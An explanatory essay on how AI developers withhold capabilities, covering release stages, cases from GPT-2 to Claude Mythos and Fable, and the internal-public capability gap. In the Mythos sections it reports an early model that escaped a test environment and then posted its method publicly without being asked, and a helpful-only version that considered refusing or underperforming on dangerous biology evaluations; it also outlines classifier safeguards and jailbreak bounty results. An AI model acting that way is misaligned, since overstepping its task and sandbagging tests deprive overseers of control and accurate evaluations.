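# The governance of AI capabilities withheld from release

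## What does it mean to withhold an AI capability?

A withheld AI capability is something that an AI system can do, or that its holder could readily make it do, but that the holder keeps from general use. The holder is usually a company that trains frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though governments can hold such capabilities too. The capability may be in a model that nobody outside the company has ever used, or in a product on general sale with filters that block certain tasks. Governing withheld capabilities means deciding who may hold them, who may use them, and which outsiders have a right to know about them.

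Some withholding is routine. Delaney and Acharya note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. They approve of this delay because the companies use it for testing, but they worry about the growing incentive to keep a model internal permanently and use it there. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that Anthropic did not intend to release and that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, a small sample, half had expected companies to keep the models internal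 and a fifth had expected public deployment.

### From training to release

A frontier model begins as a very large neural network, which is made of simple connected processing units. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run that data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in any particular way. Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples, or with rewards for good answers. Fine-tuning takes far less computing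 power than pre-training, so the words "could readily make it do" in the definition above may cover abilities that a model does not show today but could gain from one more round of it.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run or fine-tune the model.

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from doing what its weights would otherwise allow. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting who may open an account, and running classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and intervene when they detect a forbidden topic. For research and testing, companies keep versions of their models without the refusals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes such a "helpful-only" model as one that always complies with the user's requests, including harmful ones.

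Developers need helpful-only versions for capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it normally agrees to do. A model that declines every question about pathogens will score badly on a test of pathogen knowledge, even if it could answer them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the document in which the company published the models' test results, reports that expert testers worked with an early helpful-only version for this reason. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. Scores also depend on how much computing power the model may spend on an answer and which tools testers connect to it, so an evaluation result is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do. Stix and colleagues add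 that developers tend to discover some abilities, good and bad, only once their own staff have started using the model, which means a company can withhold a capability without knowing that it exists.

The next step is usually internal deployment, in which the organisation that built an AI system uses it for real work, without outside users. The internal version often differs from anything on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list reduced safeguards, access to the company's own code, and the ability to launch training runs. Employees may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that govern the model's behaviour, which outside customers cannot do.

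Researchers disagree about which systems count as internally deployed. Stix and colleagues include a system only if it is available exclusively to the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models on sale that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining the systems that train the next model. They define internal deployment by the task instead. The objection has force, but much of it no longer applies if the definition covers configurations rather than models. An unfiltered version that runs only inside the company is available exclusively to the developer, even when a filtered version is on sale.

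After internal use, a developer may give access to selected partners (restricted release, or trusted access) and then to the public, sometimes pausing between steps to watch for harm (staged release). Public release can also be more or less open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises two older ideas about this. Solaiman describes a gradient from fully closed through hosted access to downloadable weights and full openness, with the developer losing some control at each step. Shevlane proposes "structured access", in which the developer keeps the weights and offers the capability through an interface that it can monitor and shut off. Once the weights have been downloaded, the developer can no longer withhold the capability, because nobody can recall them.

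The stages overlap in practice. Testing continues while staff use the model, and fine-tuning continues after release. Still, a holder can stop at any stage, and the stages can be only weeks apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the first wide internal use to 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review. The card, which announces access for partners only, is dated 7 April.

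### Five forms of withholding

A holder can withhold an AI capability by declining to build it despite judging it feasible, building it and shelving it, using it only internally, sharing it only with selected outsiders, or releasing a model with the ability blocked. These are easy to confuse, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a company called Halden makes models that write and check software. Based on results from its smaller models, its engineers expect the next one to find zero-days (flaws that a program's maker does not yet know of) in the software that runs pumps and valves at waterworks, and to write working attacks that exploit them. Both waterworks and anyone who wanted to cut off a town's water would want this ability.

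Halden might cancel the training run. Outsiders would then have no model to inspect, and they would have to rely on forecasts of whether the model would have had the ability and whether a rival will build it next spring anyway. From outside, the decision would look much like a shortage of chips or money. Halden could make a conditional commitment to hold off for as long as its rivals do, but somebody would then have to check the rivals. In the closest recent cases, companies delayed work on models but did not give them up for good. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic put off the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged pauses in internal training runs.

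If Halden trains the model, confirms the ability in an evaluation and then puts the weights in secure storage, the forecast no longer matters much, because the model exists and can be stolen. Delaney and Acharya observe that with the cost of frontier training runs approaching $1 billion, a finished model may be a more attractive target than a programme to build one. Halden has to decide who can access the weights, whether to keep the helpful-only version that its testers used, whether to delete the weights altogether, and who may reverse the decision to withhold the model. Releasing it later would require no new training, so a new chief executive or a bad financial quarter could be enough to change that decision.

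Suppose instead that Halden's own engineers start using the model, at first to check the company's code and later to write the software that will train its successor. Theft is still a danger, but now the conduct of the model and the staff needs supervision too. An engineer with the right permissions could use the model to attack a real waterworks. The model could damage Halden's systems during a task that nobody thought risky, or slip errors into the successor. Someone has to decide what the model may access, who reads the logs, and whether anyone outside the company learns of an accident. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November 2026, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Halden also gains from using a capability that its competitors and the public lack, so caution and commercial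 interest both favour withholding the model, and an outsider cannot easily tell which one explains the decision.

Next, Halden offers the model to thirty large waterworks and three makers of control software. The main difficulty is now choosing who gets access. A small town's waterworks that is not on the list runs the same flawed pumps, and more people now know how to find the flaws. Somebody has to choose the partners, write the terms, cut off any partner who breaks them, and decide what partners must do for everyone else when they find a flaw. Halden will probably do all of this itself, which would give a private company a say in whose water supply is protected first.

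Last, Halden sells the model to everyone, with a classifier that catches requests about control software. Fable 5 works roughly like this. In Anthropic's apps, a request that trips a classifier goes to an older model and the user gets a notice, while the API blocks the request by default. Two things then need checking: whether the block holds and what else it stops. A waterworks engineer who wants help with a harmless bug may get the weaker model too. Anthropic accepted a drawback of this sort when it prioritized its classifiers' robustness and coverage over their precision so it could launch sooner. And because the ability is still in the weights, a clever enough prompt might elicit it.

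A company can also withhold a capability in less visible ways. Halden could train a smaller model on the outputs of the large one (distillation), sell the smaller model, and keep the large one in-house. One participant in the interview study expected companies to do this, partly because of cost and partly because rivals could distil a released model themselves. If the small model never acquired the ability, there is no block for users to bypass. Halden could instead sell the full model but limit the computing power each customer can use per answer, which reduces what the model can do without changing its weights.

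One set of weights can be in several of these positions at once. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but vetted partners received the version with the relevant safeguards lifted, while the general public received the version with additional safeguards. It can therefore be more useful to ask which configuration a company has released, and to whom, than whether it has released the model.

### The model, its existence and its products

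Besides a model or part of what it can do, a holder can withhold the fact that the model exists, or the model's output, such as a software flaw it has found, a proof or a design. A holder can withhold some of these and not others. Halden could announce its waterworks model and let nobody use it. It could use the model for a year without telling anyone, which would make it an undisclosed model. Or it could keep the model secret and report each flaw anonymously to the software's maker.

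Anthropic's Model 2 is a withheld model whose existence is public. A developer can also keep a withheld model's existence secret. Examples of this are harder to find, but an accidental leak in July 2025 gives some idea of it. According to Delaney and Acharya, a staff member at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 internal language models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Outsiders learned from the leak that xAI had at least that many internal models.

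A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, became public while the model that helped produce it remained unreleased. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented the proof in November 2026, having produced it with the help of a research version of Claude, and that the communities around the proof-checking software Lean formally verified it. Nobody needed the model to check the proof, but its publication let rivals and governments infer roughly what an unreleased model could do.

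A software flaw found by a withheld model has to be handled differently from a proof. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model found "thousands" of high-severity vulnerabilities within about a month, and that 99 percent of them had not yet been fixed. An attacker who obtained that list would have little need for the model. The details of a flaw are mostly harmless once users have installed the fix, but the design of a new pathogen would have to stay secret indefinitely. Rules written for one will not work for the other, and withholding the model does not alone make either of them safer.

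The distinction also affects what outsiders can reasonably demand. Telling a regulator that a model exists, and broadly how far its abilities exceed those of the public version, burdens a company much less than granting access does. Charnock and colleagues include the comparison with the public version among the four disclosures they would ask for first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers and the public know particularly little about systems used only inside AI companies, so even this limited disclosure would add to what they know.

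### Why product law fits poorly

Law on dangerous goods has mostly developed around the sale of products. A manufacturer designs and finishes a product, then puts it on sale, and its duties to test, warn and compensate begin at about that time. Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulation has inherited three assumptions from this pattern: that development comes before deployment, that the risk comes from outside use, and that obligations begin at market entry.

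All of them fit Halden's case poorly. When Halden cancels the model, shelves it or uses it internally, there is no sale to which a duty could attach. When it sells the filtered version, a regulator examining the product would see only the safer of two configurations, while Halden ran the unfiltered one internally. Development and use also overlap once the model is helping to build its successor. Engineers can change an internal model every week because no customers are asking for a stable version, so a certificate issued in March may no longer describe the model in May.

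Release has merits as a legal trigger. It is public, it has a clear date, and duties that begin there leave research alone. Release also lets users, journalists, competitors and independent researchers find problems without a government order. A duty that starts earlier cannot rely on them. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting circular problem, in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Some recent AI laws, including California's, mention internal use, though their definitions of deployment differ.

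Other dangerous activities are supervised long before anything is for sale. In the United States, nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing. Delaney and Acharya use the example of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which are regulated even if they have no product to market. The comparison carries over to AI in that duties start at possession, but it doesn't extend to how hazards are identified. A laboratory generally knows which organisms it holds, so an inspector can work from a list, whereas an AI developer learns what its system can do only after building it, and sometimes only after months of use. A licence tied to a list of known hazards would therefore come too late for abilities that nobody predicted.

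## Which AI capabilities have been withheld, and why?

Few cases of withheld AI capabilities are publicly known, and almost all involve two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. These cases are a biased sample, since a company that withholds a capability quietly leaves little public evidence. The cases below are known because the developer announced the decision or because a leak or press report revealed it.

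### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the language model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights). OpenAI said it would withhold the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, and release only a model less than a tenth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse.

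OpenAI did not expect the restriction to hold for long. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what should be published. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some claimed that OpenAI withheld the model only to generate media hype.

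In May, OpenAI switched to a staged release, publishing a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and sharing the larger ones with research partners. By August, when it published a version with 774 million, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its partners found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, against 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples. They also found that detection software had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s, whereas OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9 percent.

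OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November anyway. Readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public, so the added risk looked small. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was limited evidence because it predated the full release and so covered mainly the smaller versions, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

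OpenAI learned more about misuse from GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which it began offering in June 2020 through an interface it controlled. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had designed its defences mainly against political disinformation, and had capped the length of outputs because earlier influence campaigns used long articles. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations. A company that withholds a model to prevent one kind of misuse may therefore be guarding against the wrong one, and may not find out until people use the model. This is a reason to release a model gradually, through an interface the developer can monitor, rather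 than keep it in-house.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) would arrive in one sudden jump. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, as saying that none of the caution rested on such a belief. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The 2019 announcement supports his account of the history, because OpenAI's stated worries then were spam, impersonation and fake news, none of which depends on a sudden jump. It is much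 harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because one would expect nine months without visible misuse whether the precaution was sensible or the danger was exaggerated.

### Voices, watermarks and open weights

OpenAI's next well-documented case was Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company first developed it in late 2022. In September 2023, OpenAI used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies, with professional actors' voices, but did not let users copy voices of their choice. Later that year it began private tests with a few partners. One was a health system whose doctors restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using the audio from a video she had made for school.

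On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that it would preview its synthetic voice technology but not release it widely. It mentioned the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year. It thought any wide release would need safeguards, including a check that the original speaker had agreed and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to imitate. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers.

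BGR reported more than a year later that Voice Engine was still unreleased. OpenAI now offers copied voices to some businesses, which must supply a second recording in which the speaker consents. It cites safe use as the reason for limiting eligibility. Whether or not this service uses Voice Engine, the capability has moved from a private trial to a release that remains restricted.

OpenAI's text watermarking tool is an unusual case because it was meant to prevent misuse, so withholding it deprived teachers and editors of a possible defence. A text watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which software can detect but readers do not notice. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year, and that nearly a third of ChatGPT users in a company survey said it would put them off using ChatGPT. OpenAI's stated reasons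 were that determined users could evade the watermark and that it might stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the second delay was for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", he wrote, as Silicon UK reported. Aidan Clark, who led the work, said more broadly that the team wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis". The company was under pressure from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap open models had drawn wide attention that January. Delay therefore had a commercial cost, which makes the safety explanation more believable, though an unfinished product would have caused the same delay. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025 under the name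 gpt-oss.

### Claude Mythos, 2026

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for about a month when the public learned of it. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported on draft blog posts that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible database, and the company then acknowledged that it was testing the model. On 7 April, Anthropic formally announced that it would not make the model generally available, but would share it with selected organisations for defensive security work, in a programme it called Project Glasswing.

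Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model largely because the model could find and exploit software flaws, according to its system card. In a footnote, Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, had not required the restriction. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. He also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

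Anthropic said it would offer models of this class to everyone only after it had developed new safeguards and tried them on its less capable Opus models. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. It suspended both on 12 June after an order from the US government, and restored general access on 1 July. It kept the two-version arrangement when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and version 5.2 followed on 9 November.

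Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and differ only in the software around them. When someone sends Fable 5 a request, a small program called a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of a forbidden subject. If it finds any, it passes the exchange to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Claude Opus 4.8 usually takes over when an exchange is blocked. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved such a switch, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. For Mythos 5, the company turned off the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned a configuration for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on.

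In one hacking test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns. Members of the public seeking rewards had more than 1,000 hours to break the safeguards but submitted no universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had made some progress towards one in a short trial.

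| What the holder withheld | Stated reason | Days until broad release | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 (February 2019) | Fake news, impersonation, spam | About 260 | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019; several groups replicated the model |
| Voice Engine's copying of any voice (March 2024) | Impersonation, especially in an election year | No broad release | Voice copying for eligible customers, with recorded consent |
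| Text watermarking tool (reported August 2024) | Easy to evade; possible stigma for some users | No release by the time of the report | Public debate about commercial motives |
| Open-weight model (second delay, July 2025) | More safety tests | About 25 | Release of the weights as gpt-oss |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Finding and exploiting software flaws | 63, counting Fable 5 | A public model of the same class, with hacking abilities blocked |

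The 63 days apply only to general ability. Fable 5 gave the public a model with about the same general ability as Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, and the hacking ability that Anthropic gave as its main reason for withholding it is still available only to selected users.

### What each motive predicts

The companies explained these decisions mainly by safety, except in the case of the watermark. A company could withhold a model because it fears misuse or copying, because the model behaves unreliably, because computing power is scarce, or because it wants a private advantage or publicity. Several of these reasons may apply at once. Each has different implications for who gets access, when the restriction ends and what stays blocked afterwards. Mythos is the best-documented case for comparing them.

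If Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked computing power, we would expect it to have set a high price and released the model widely once it became cheaper to run. Much of this happened. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* quotes the leaked draft as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve". Partners paid $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic still rationed Fable 5, including it in subscriptions for only two weeks at first, because it could not predict demand. Graham's remark that the company had never planned a general release of the preview version also fits this explanation. However, a lack of computing power does not explain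 why Fable 5 declines to write exploits.

Unreliable behaviour was a concern in the spring, but it was probably not the decisive reason for withholding Mythos Preview. An early version escaped from a test environment, as testers had asked it to, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic warned its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse. If behaviour had been the main obstacle, however, one would expect the model in general release to behave better, and Anthropic rated Mythos 5, the network underlying Fable 5, slightly behind Mythos Preview in its tests of behaviour. This comparison does not rule the motive out, because Fable's blocks may limit the damage that a reckless model could do.

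A company seeking private advantage would use the model itself, keep it from competitors and release it only when they had nearly caught up. Anthropic's staff did have Mythos-class models for 15 weeks before the public got one. Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, but the terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, so they could not freely use the model to build competing products. The timing of the release fits less well, because it came sooner than Graham's earliest estimate of when rivals would have similar models. However, Axios added to its story on the announcement that OpenAI was finalising a similar model. Private advantage seems a better explanation for a model such as Model 2, which Anthropic had no plan to release, than for Mythos.

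Concern about copying is clearer in Fable 5, which has a classifier that looks for distillation attempts. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks. Another safeguard restricts work on building frontier language models, which Anthropic justifies by the risk of speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, says more bluntly that Anthropic doesn't want its rivals to use the model for advanced machine learning. Both explanations may be accurate, because the restriction would protect the public from careless developers while also protecting Anthropic from competition. Its existence doesn't show which purpose mattered more.

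If concern about misuse explains why a capability is withheld, defenders should get access first, release should wait for working safeguards, and the dangerous ability should stay blocked when everything else becomes available. All three happened with Mythos. Anthropic also made its own product less useful by having Fable 5 hand most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to a weaker model. The company's formal rules required none of this. Its compliance framework for cyber risk placed even Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers, for models that still need human help with large operations, so Anthropic could have reversed the restriction without breaking a stated rule. Concern about misuse best explains what remains blocked, while cost probably accounts for a good part of the timing.

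A publicity motive is hard to test this way, because a company that sincerely fears misuse and one that wants attention would both announce the danger prominently. Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but expected that the caution was warranted in this case. A better test is whether the model could do what Anthropic claimed, which critics soon disputed.

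### Did Mythos justify the restriction?

The most disputed figure came from a test on Firefox 147, a version of the web browser whose flaws Mozilla had since fixed. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and five attempts per group to turn a crash into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4 percent. Anthropic's June system card reports 70.8 percent for the same model, in a comparison that ran every model with the same supporting software. Opus 4.8, the best Claude model on general sale just before Fable 5, scored 8.8 percent.

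Sceptics pointed out that the test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's other layers of defence, so a successful attack would not have taken over a user's computer. They also noted that Mythos had not found these flaws itself. Most damagingly, Anthropic's own card shows that almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When the testers removed them, the model mostly made partial progress, and critics put its rate of complete attacks at under 5 percent.

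Some critics went further and wrote that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Mythos once the two bugs were gone. The system card contradicts this. Sonnet did better without the two bugs than with them, but Mythos still outperformed it. Anthropic also reported that Mythos could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

The 72 percent therefore mostly measures how reliably Mythos picks out the most promising flaw in a set and exploits it, not the share of browser flaws it can exploit. That reliability matters for security because an attacker needs only one working attack. But it also means that fixing a few flaws could remove most of the danger in a given program, which supports giving the software's maker early access more than it supports a long restriction.

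In another independent test, all eight open models identified one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, including a model with only 3.6 billion active parameters that cost 11 cents per million tokens. If cheap models that anyone can download find the same flaws, restricting Mythos protects very little. How strongly the test supports this conclusion depends on how much of the search the testers had already done, because recognising a mistake in a short passage of code is far easier than finding it somewhere in an operating system. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search of 1,000 runs that cost about $20,000 in computing.

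Mozilla gave the most direct reply to the objections about Firefox. Two weeks after the announcement, it reported using Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the browser. These flaws were in the actual product, and Mozilla's own engineers had to spend time fixing them. The number does not show how many an attacker could have exploited, or how many an older model would have found.

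The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could attack simulated networks, rather than exploit single flaws. In conclusions that Anthropic published in June, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had matched Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, completing the whole attack in six of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the only model to have completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed a newer simulation that had some basic defences but nobody actively responding to the attack. The institute judged both models capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks to which they already had access, which is a serious ability but well short of being able to break into anything.

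Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-generated security reports, which had been obviously wrong or of low quality, suddenly improved. The Decoder presents this as independent confirmation of Anthropic's warning. But very few people had access to Mythos at the time, so the improvement presumably came mostly from models already on sale. His account therefore supports Anthropic's view of where the technology was heading more than its claim that Mythos in particular needed restricting.

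Anthropic's later results help to reconcile the two sides. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6, the best Claude model on general sale in April, scored 66.6. Opus 4.8, on general sale by the end of May, scored 78.1, so publicly available Claude models had nearly caught up on this task within two months. Mythos Preview had a larger lead in turning flaws into attacks, as the Firefox results show. In a test on hundreds of open-source projects, it took control of the target program 12 times, while Opus 4.8 never did.

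The sceptics were thus largely right that finding flaws did not require Mythos, and Anthropic had good grounds for treating the model's skill at exploiting them as exceptional. The restriction therefore hurt defenders outside the programme less than it first appeared to, because they could already do much of the searching with models on general sale. Their harder problem was fixing the flaws they found before attackers obtained a model that could exploit them.

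## How far ahead of public models are internal ones?

The internal-public gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. People express it in months or in capability. It partly determines how long defenders have before attackers get a stronger model.

A gap in months is the time between a developer's staff getting a model and the public getting one that is equally capable. It can be calculated for older models, but any figure for today's best internal model is a forecast, because the public doesn't yet have a model that capable. A gap in capability is the difference between an internal and a public model's results on the same test on the same day. Measuring it requires no forecast, but someone, usually the developer, has to test the internal model, and the size of the gap varies greatly with the choice of test.

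Release dates are the easiest evidence to find, but they are misleading. *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, gives the example of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. That delay measures only how long one model waited. By the end of it, OpenAI may have had a better model internally, and a rival may already have been selling one as good as o3. Measuring delays also leaves out models that are never released. A release can also be partial, as with Fable 5, which left the gap in hacking ability between internal and public models open.

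The gap also widens and narrows within weeks. By 8 June 2026, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos-class models for 15 weeks, while the best Claude model available to the public was Opus 4.8. The release of Fable 5 the next day closed most of Anthropic's gap in general ability. Fable 5's suspension reopened the gap from 12 June to 1 July, and in July the company finished training a stronger model. Depending on the day, a measurement that summer could have shown almost no gap or one of more than three months.

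### Estimates from 2026

The America First Policy Institute estimates that, as of early 2026, undisclosed models are about two months ahead of the public frontier. It doesn't explain how it reached this figure, and it has some reason to stress the gap because it wants the government to have access to such models. The figure is still plausible. The institute points out that developers need weeks before release to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve it on the tasks customers care about.

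Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), report that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company formally announced it. This matches the dates in the system card, which are 42 days apart. The public waited 15 weeks to use a model of that class. The two-month estimate falls between these figures and doesn't conflict with either, since each measures something different.

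Anthropic's Model 2 is the best-documented case of a capability gap. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, Anthropic described the model as slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though worse in some areas. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (long tasks in which the model acts by itself). The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

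The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. thezvi highlights two results in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. CoBench tests whether models can find the root causes of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model scoring about 85 percent could fully substitute for its research staff.

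The CoBench results probably exaggerate Model 2's lead. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, and Model 2 could presumably solve most of those too. If Anthropic had removed half the original problems, and every model could solve them, putting them back would cut the 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 to about six points. By contrast, thezvi guesses that the index understates Model 2's abilities, because Anthropic had little reason to give an internal research tool broad general skills. The index is the better guide to what the public is missing, while CoBench is more relevant to how much the model helps Anthropic build its successors.

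Newer models soon overtook Model 2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists two more unreleased models, Model 3, whose training run ended in August–September, and Model 4, whose run ended in September–October. At that pace, about two newer models would finish training while a model waited 15 weeks for release.

Mathematics offers evidence from outside the companies' own tests. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya noted that OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 but would hold back for months another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the most prestigious school mathematics competition. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a far more impressive result from an unreleased model, but it is only weak evidence about the gap, because a fair comparison would give a public model the same problem, mathematician and computing budget.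 The budget may matter as much as the model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times the computing power of ordinary users. If he is even roughly right, part of the gap would remain after a company released all its models.

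### Converting months into capability

If capability on some measure doubles every D months, a lead of L months is L/D doublings, so the internal model is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

The usual measure, tracked by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is the length of task a model can complete reliably, based on how long the task would take a person. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this length has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. At the faster rate, a two-month lead multiplies task length by 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, and a six-month lead multiplies it by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the best public model could handle ten-hour tasks, the internal one could handle tasks of about 14 hours with a two-month lead and 28 hours with a six-month lead.

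| Lead | Factor if capability doubles every 7 months | Factor if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The formula can also convert a capability gap into months. If an internal model can complete tasks 50 percent longer than those its public counterpart can complete, it is ahead by 4 × log₂(1.5), or about 2.3 months at the faster pace. A lead that stays the same in months represents a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up, which is a good reason to report both measures.

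The formula for measuring the gap stops working when a test saturates, meaning that models reach the top of what it can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A successor that could work for 30 hours might get the same result, and the measured gap would be zero. The same page reports that models went from reproducing about 20 percent of the research on a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Percentage scores also don't fit the formula, since a model at 62.8 percent cannot double its score.

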